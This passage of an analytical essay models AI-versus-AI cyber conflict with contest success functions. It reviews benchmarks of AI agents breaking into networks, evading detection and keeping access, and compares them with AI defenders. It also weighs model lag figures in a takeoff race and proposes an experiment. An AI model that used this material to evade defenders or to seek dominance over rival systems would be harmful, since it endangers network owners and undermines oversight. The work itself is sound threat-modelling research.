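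Nobody was defending these networks. The models started with access to them, and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. In the notation of a contest success function, AISI measured F(A, 0), the attacker's success when the defender makes no effort. The plain ratio form predicts certain success in this case, yet the first version failed seven times out of ten. The network itself puts up resistance, which a head start for the defender can represent:

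P = A / (A + D + b)

When D is zero, a success rate of 0.3 means b is about 2.3 times A, and 0.6 means b is about 0.67 times A. If both rates are accurate, the newer version was about 3.5 times as strong as the first, relative to the network.

These tests can't show how quickly the attacker's chances fall once someone actively defends. For the newer version, A = 1 and b = 0.67, which gives a success rate of 0.60. Adding one unit of defense would lower that rate to 0.38 if the unit counts the same as a unit of attack, or to 0.09 if it counts ten times as much, and AISI's results are consistent with both.

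Later models have made such tests less informative. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly complete the same network. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* uses harder targets, including current software and devices with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Average success rose from 27 to 59 percent in multi-stage attacks, but only from 51 to 52 percent in evasion tasks. Evasion matters most when defenders are watching, so progress against undefended networks may overstate progress against defended ones.

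### When someone defends

Automatic defenses alone make a large difference. *CyberPersistBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can keep their access to systems they have already broken into. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 52 of 128 tasks with the systems' security controls off and in 17 of the same tasks with them on, so its odds of success fell from 0.68 to 0.15. In the ratio form, this is equivalent to multiplying the defender's weight, w, by about 4.5.

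Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put AI agents on both sides. Opus 4.6 attacked two networks for an hour each, and the table shows the results when the same model also defended them.

| Defense | Targets captured, 6 machines | Targets captured, 30 machines | Cost of defense, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 | none |
| One agent guarding one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 | about $2 |
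| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $63 |
| One agent controlling every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 | $1.31 |

The results resemble Garfinkel and Dafoe's invasion model. When the defender guarded one web server in the smaller network, the attacker got in through a second server with the same flaw. Covering every machine stopped the attack completely. The outcome here depended on control of the machines rather than the number of agents, since a single agent with access to all 30 machines did as well as 30 separate agents, at about a fiftieth of the cost.

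The smaller alias2-mini, which had captured nothing as an attacker, defended as well as Opus 4.6 when it covered every machine. An AI system may therefore need separate capability scores for attack and defense.

However, the successful defenders of the larger network made every server unreachable by blocking all connections. A company that did this would keep intruders out but also halt its own business. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, measured the effect of requiring the defender to keep its services running. In 23 matches of 15 minutes each, two AI teams attacked each other's machine while defending their own.

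| Result | Share of the 46 teams |
|---|---|
| Broke into the opponent's machine | 28% |
| Fixed at least one flaw in their own | 54% |
| Fixed a flaw and kept services running | 24% |
| Did both and kept every intruder out | 15% |

Defense looks easier than attack if fixing one flaw counts as success, but not under the two stricter definitions. Of the 23 matches, which used a 2025 model, 12 ended in a draw, so a success function for this kind of contest would have to allow for draws. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) also finds that attackers had little success in matches between models.

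Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tested two larger and more realistic networks. On one, an Opus 4.6 defender reduced the number of captured machines from 11 to 6 and lengthened the attack from about 4 hours to 12. But an earlier undefended attack had also captured only six, partly because some machines crashed. On the other network, with a defender present, the attacker captured nothing in just under seven hours. Without a defender, it had taken about 48 hours over several sessions to capture everything, and had captured only three machines in one four-hour session. The defender probably helped in both cases, but it's impossible to tell by how much from single runs. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which sells such agents.

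### How far behind the follower is

Under the timing rule, speed can replace some lead time. A follower that starts ten days later can offset that lag by cutting its defense time from 20 days to 10, unless the lag is longer than the attack time.

Most public figures on lags come from Epoch AI, a research organization whose Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports Epoch AI's figures on how long each model kept the top score. Epoch AI also compares closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run, and American models with Chinese ones.

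| Comparison | Length |
|---|---|
| Typical (median) time a model stays on top, since GPT-4 lost its lead | about 7 weeks |
| Open-weight models behind the best closed models, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Chinese models behind American ones, since 2023 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones at hacking, measured by AISI | 4 to 7 months |

The choice between these figures can change the predicted outcome. Suppose an attack takes 100 days and a defense takes 20. With a lag of seven weeks, the follower finishes its defense 69 days after the leader's takeoff and survives. With a lag of four months, it finishes after about 140 days, and the leader wins.

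The lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is the time between the starts of two systems' takeoffs, and none of these figures measures it. Epoch's comparisons depend on models that developers have released or let others test, and a developer may use a model internally for months before doing either. A model can also lose the top place to its own developer's next model, even though no rival has caught up.

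A gap in scores doesn't convert into a fixed amount of time either. Open-weight models were on average 8 points behind the leading closed models, a lag of four months. Epoch notes that the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was similar, but OpenAI released them more than eight months apart. The lag also varies by skill. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks.

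Tests can also understate the gap between models that get almost everything right. Epoch AI explains that this made GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview look similar on several benchmarks, although the April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. A three-point difference near the top of an easy test could correspond to a difference in ability large enough to decide a conflict.

Even a perfect measure of today's gap might not predict the gap at takeoff. A four-month lead could grow to a year if the leader used its models to speed up its own research, or shrink to days if the follower stole a copy of the leader's model.

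### An experiment to estimate the function

Researchers could estimate a success function for AI conflict by giving both sides different amounts of resources and recording which side wins. They might build one network, give the attacker 25, 50 or 100 million tokens and the defender 0, 25, 50 or 100 million, and run each of the 12 combinations many times. Assigning the budgets at random would avoid a problem with historical battles, in which generals send more troops where they expect a harder fight.

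For each run, the researchers would record how many machines the attacker captured, how long it took, whether the defender's services kept running and whether the result was a draw. They would also have to restore the network between runs, because in RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, one AI model saved time and money by using progress that a different model had left behind.

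Researchers could use logistic regression to estimate the decisiveness parameter, m, from the runs with a defender, as with historical battles. Doubling both budgets would help distinguish the ratio form from the difference form. In the earlier example of 30,000 troops against 10,000, after both armies doubled, the attacker's chance of winning was 0.90 under the ratio form and 0.98 under the difference form.

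With 20 runs at each scale, these two predictions differ by fewer than two victories. The researchers would need about 140 runs at each scale to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If the attacker had 50 million tokens per run at the first scale and 100 million at the second, and the defender had a third as many, the tokens would cost about $24,000 at AISI's price for Opus 4.6. Building the network and running the tests would cost extra, and RAND warns that tests with active defenders are much more complex and expensive than tests without them.

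The same setup could test whether growth on both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report results for the 30-machine network only with one machine guarded and with all 30 guarded. Repeating the test with 5, 10 and 20 guarded machines, while increasing the attacker's resources in proportion, would show whether the number of captured machines rises before it falls.

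To separate the effects of the inputs, researchers would change one at a time, for example the number of copies while the total number of tokens stays fixed. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (2026) uses part of this approach in a simulation where teams of AI agents defend a region with four gates. It varies the number of intruders and keeps their AI model the same whichever model the defenders use.

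*ZERO-APT* (2026) comes closer to the full experiment. It tests four attack methods in five scenarios against three levels of defense, with 20 runs of each combination. The gaps between its own method and the others widened as the defense grew stronger, so attackers that look equal against a weak defender may differ greatly against a strong one. But the defense levels don't measure effort. The weakest defender had a false-alarm rate of 48 percent, while the other two stayed below 4 percent, and nobody can say whether the second level is twice or ten times as strong as the first.

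The experiment should also measure defense costs. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) records separate attack and defense costs across 134 simulated attacks. The defender with the lowest attack cost had the highest defense cost, and a different defender had the best overall score, so an analyst who looked only at successful attacks would have chosen the wrong defender.

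Any estimate of m would at first apply only to the models and network in the experiment. Researchers could repeat the experiment with each new generation of models to see whether m stays roughly the same as the systems grow stronger. If it did, they would have some reason to use the estimate for more advanced systems. But m may not stay the same, since in battle records its best-fitting value differed greatly between the western and eastern fronts of the same war.
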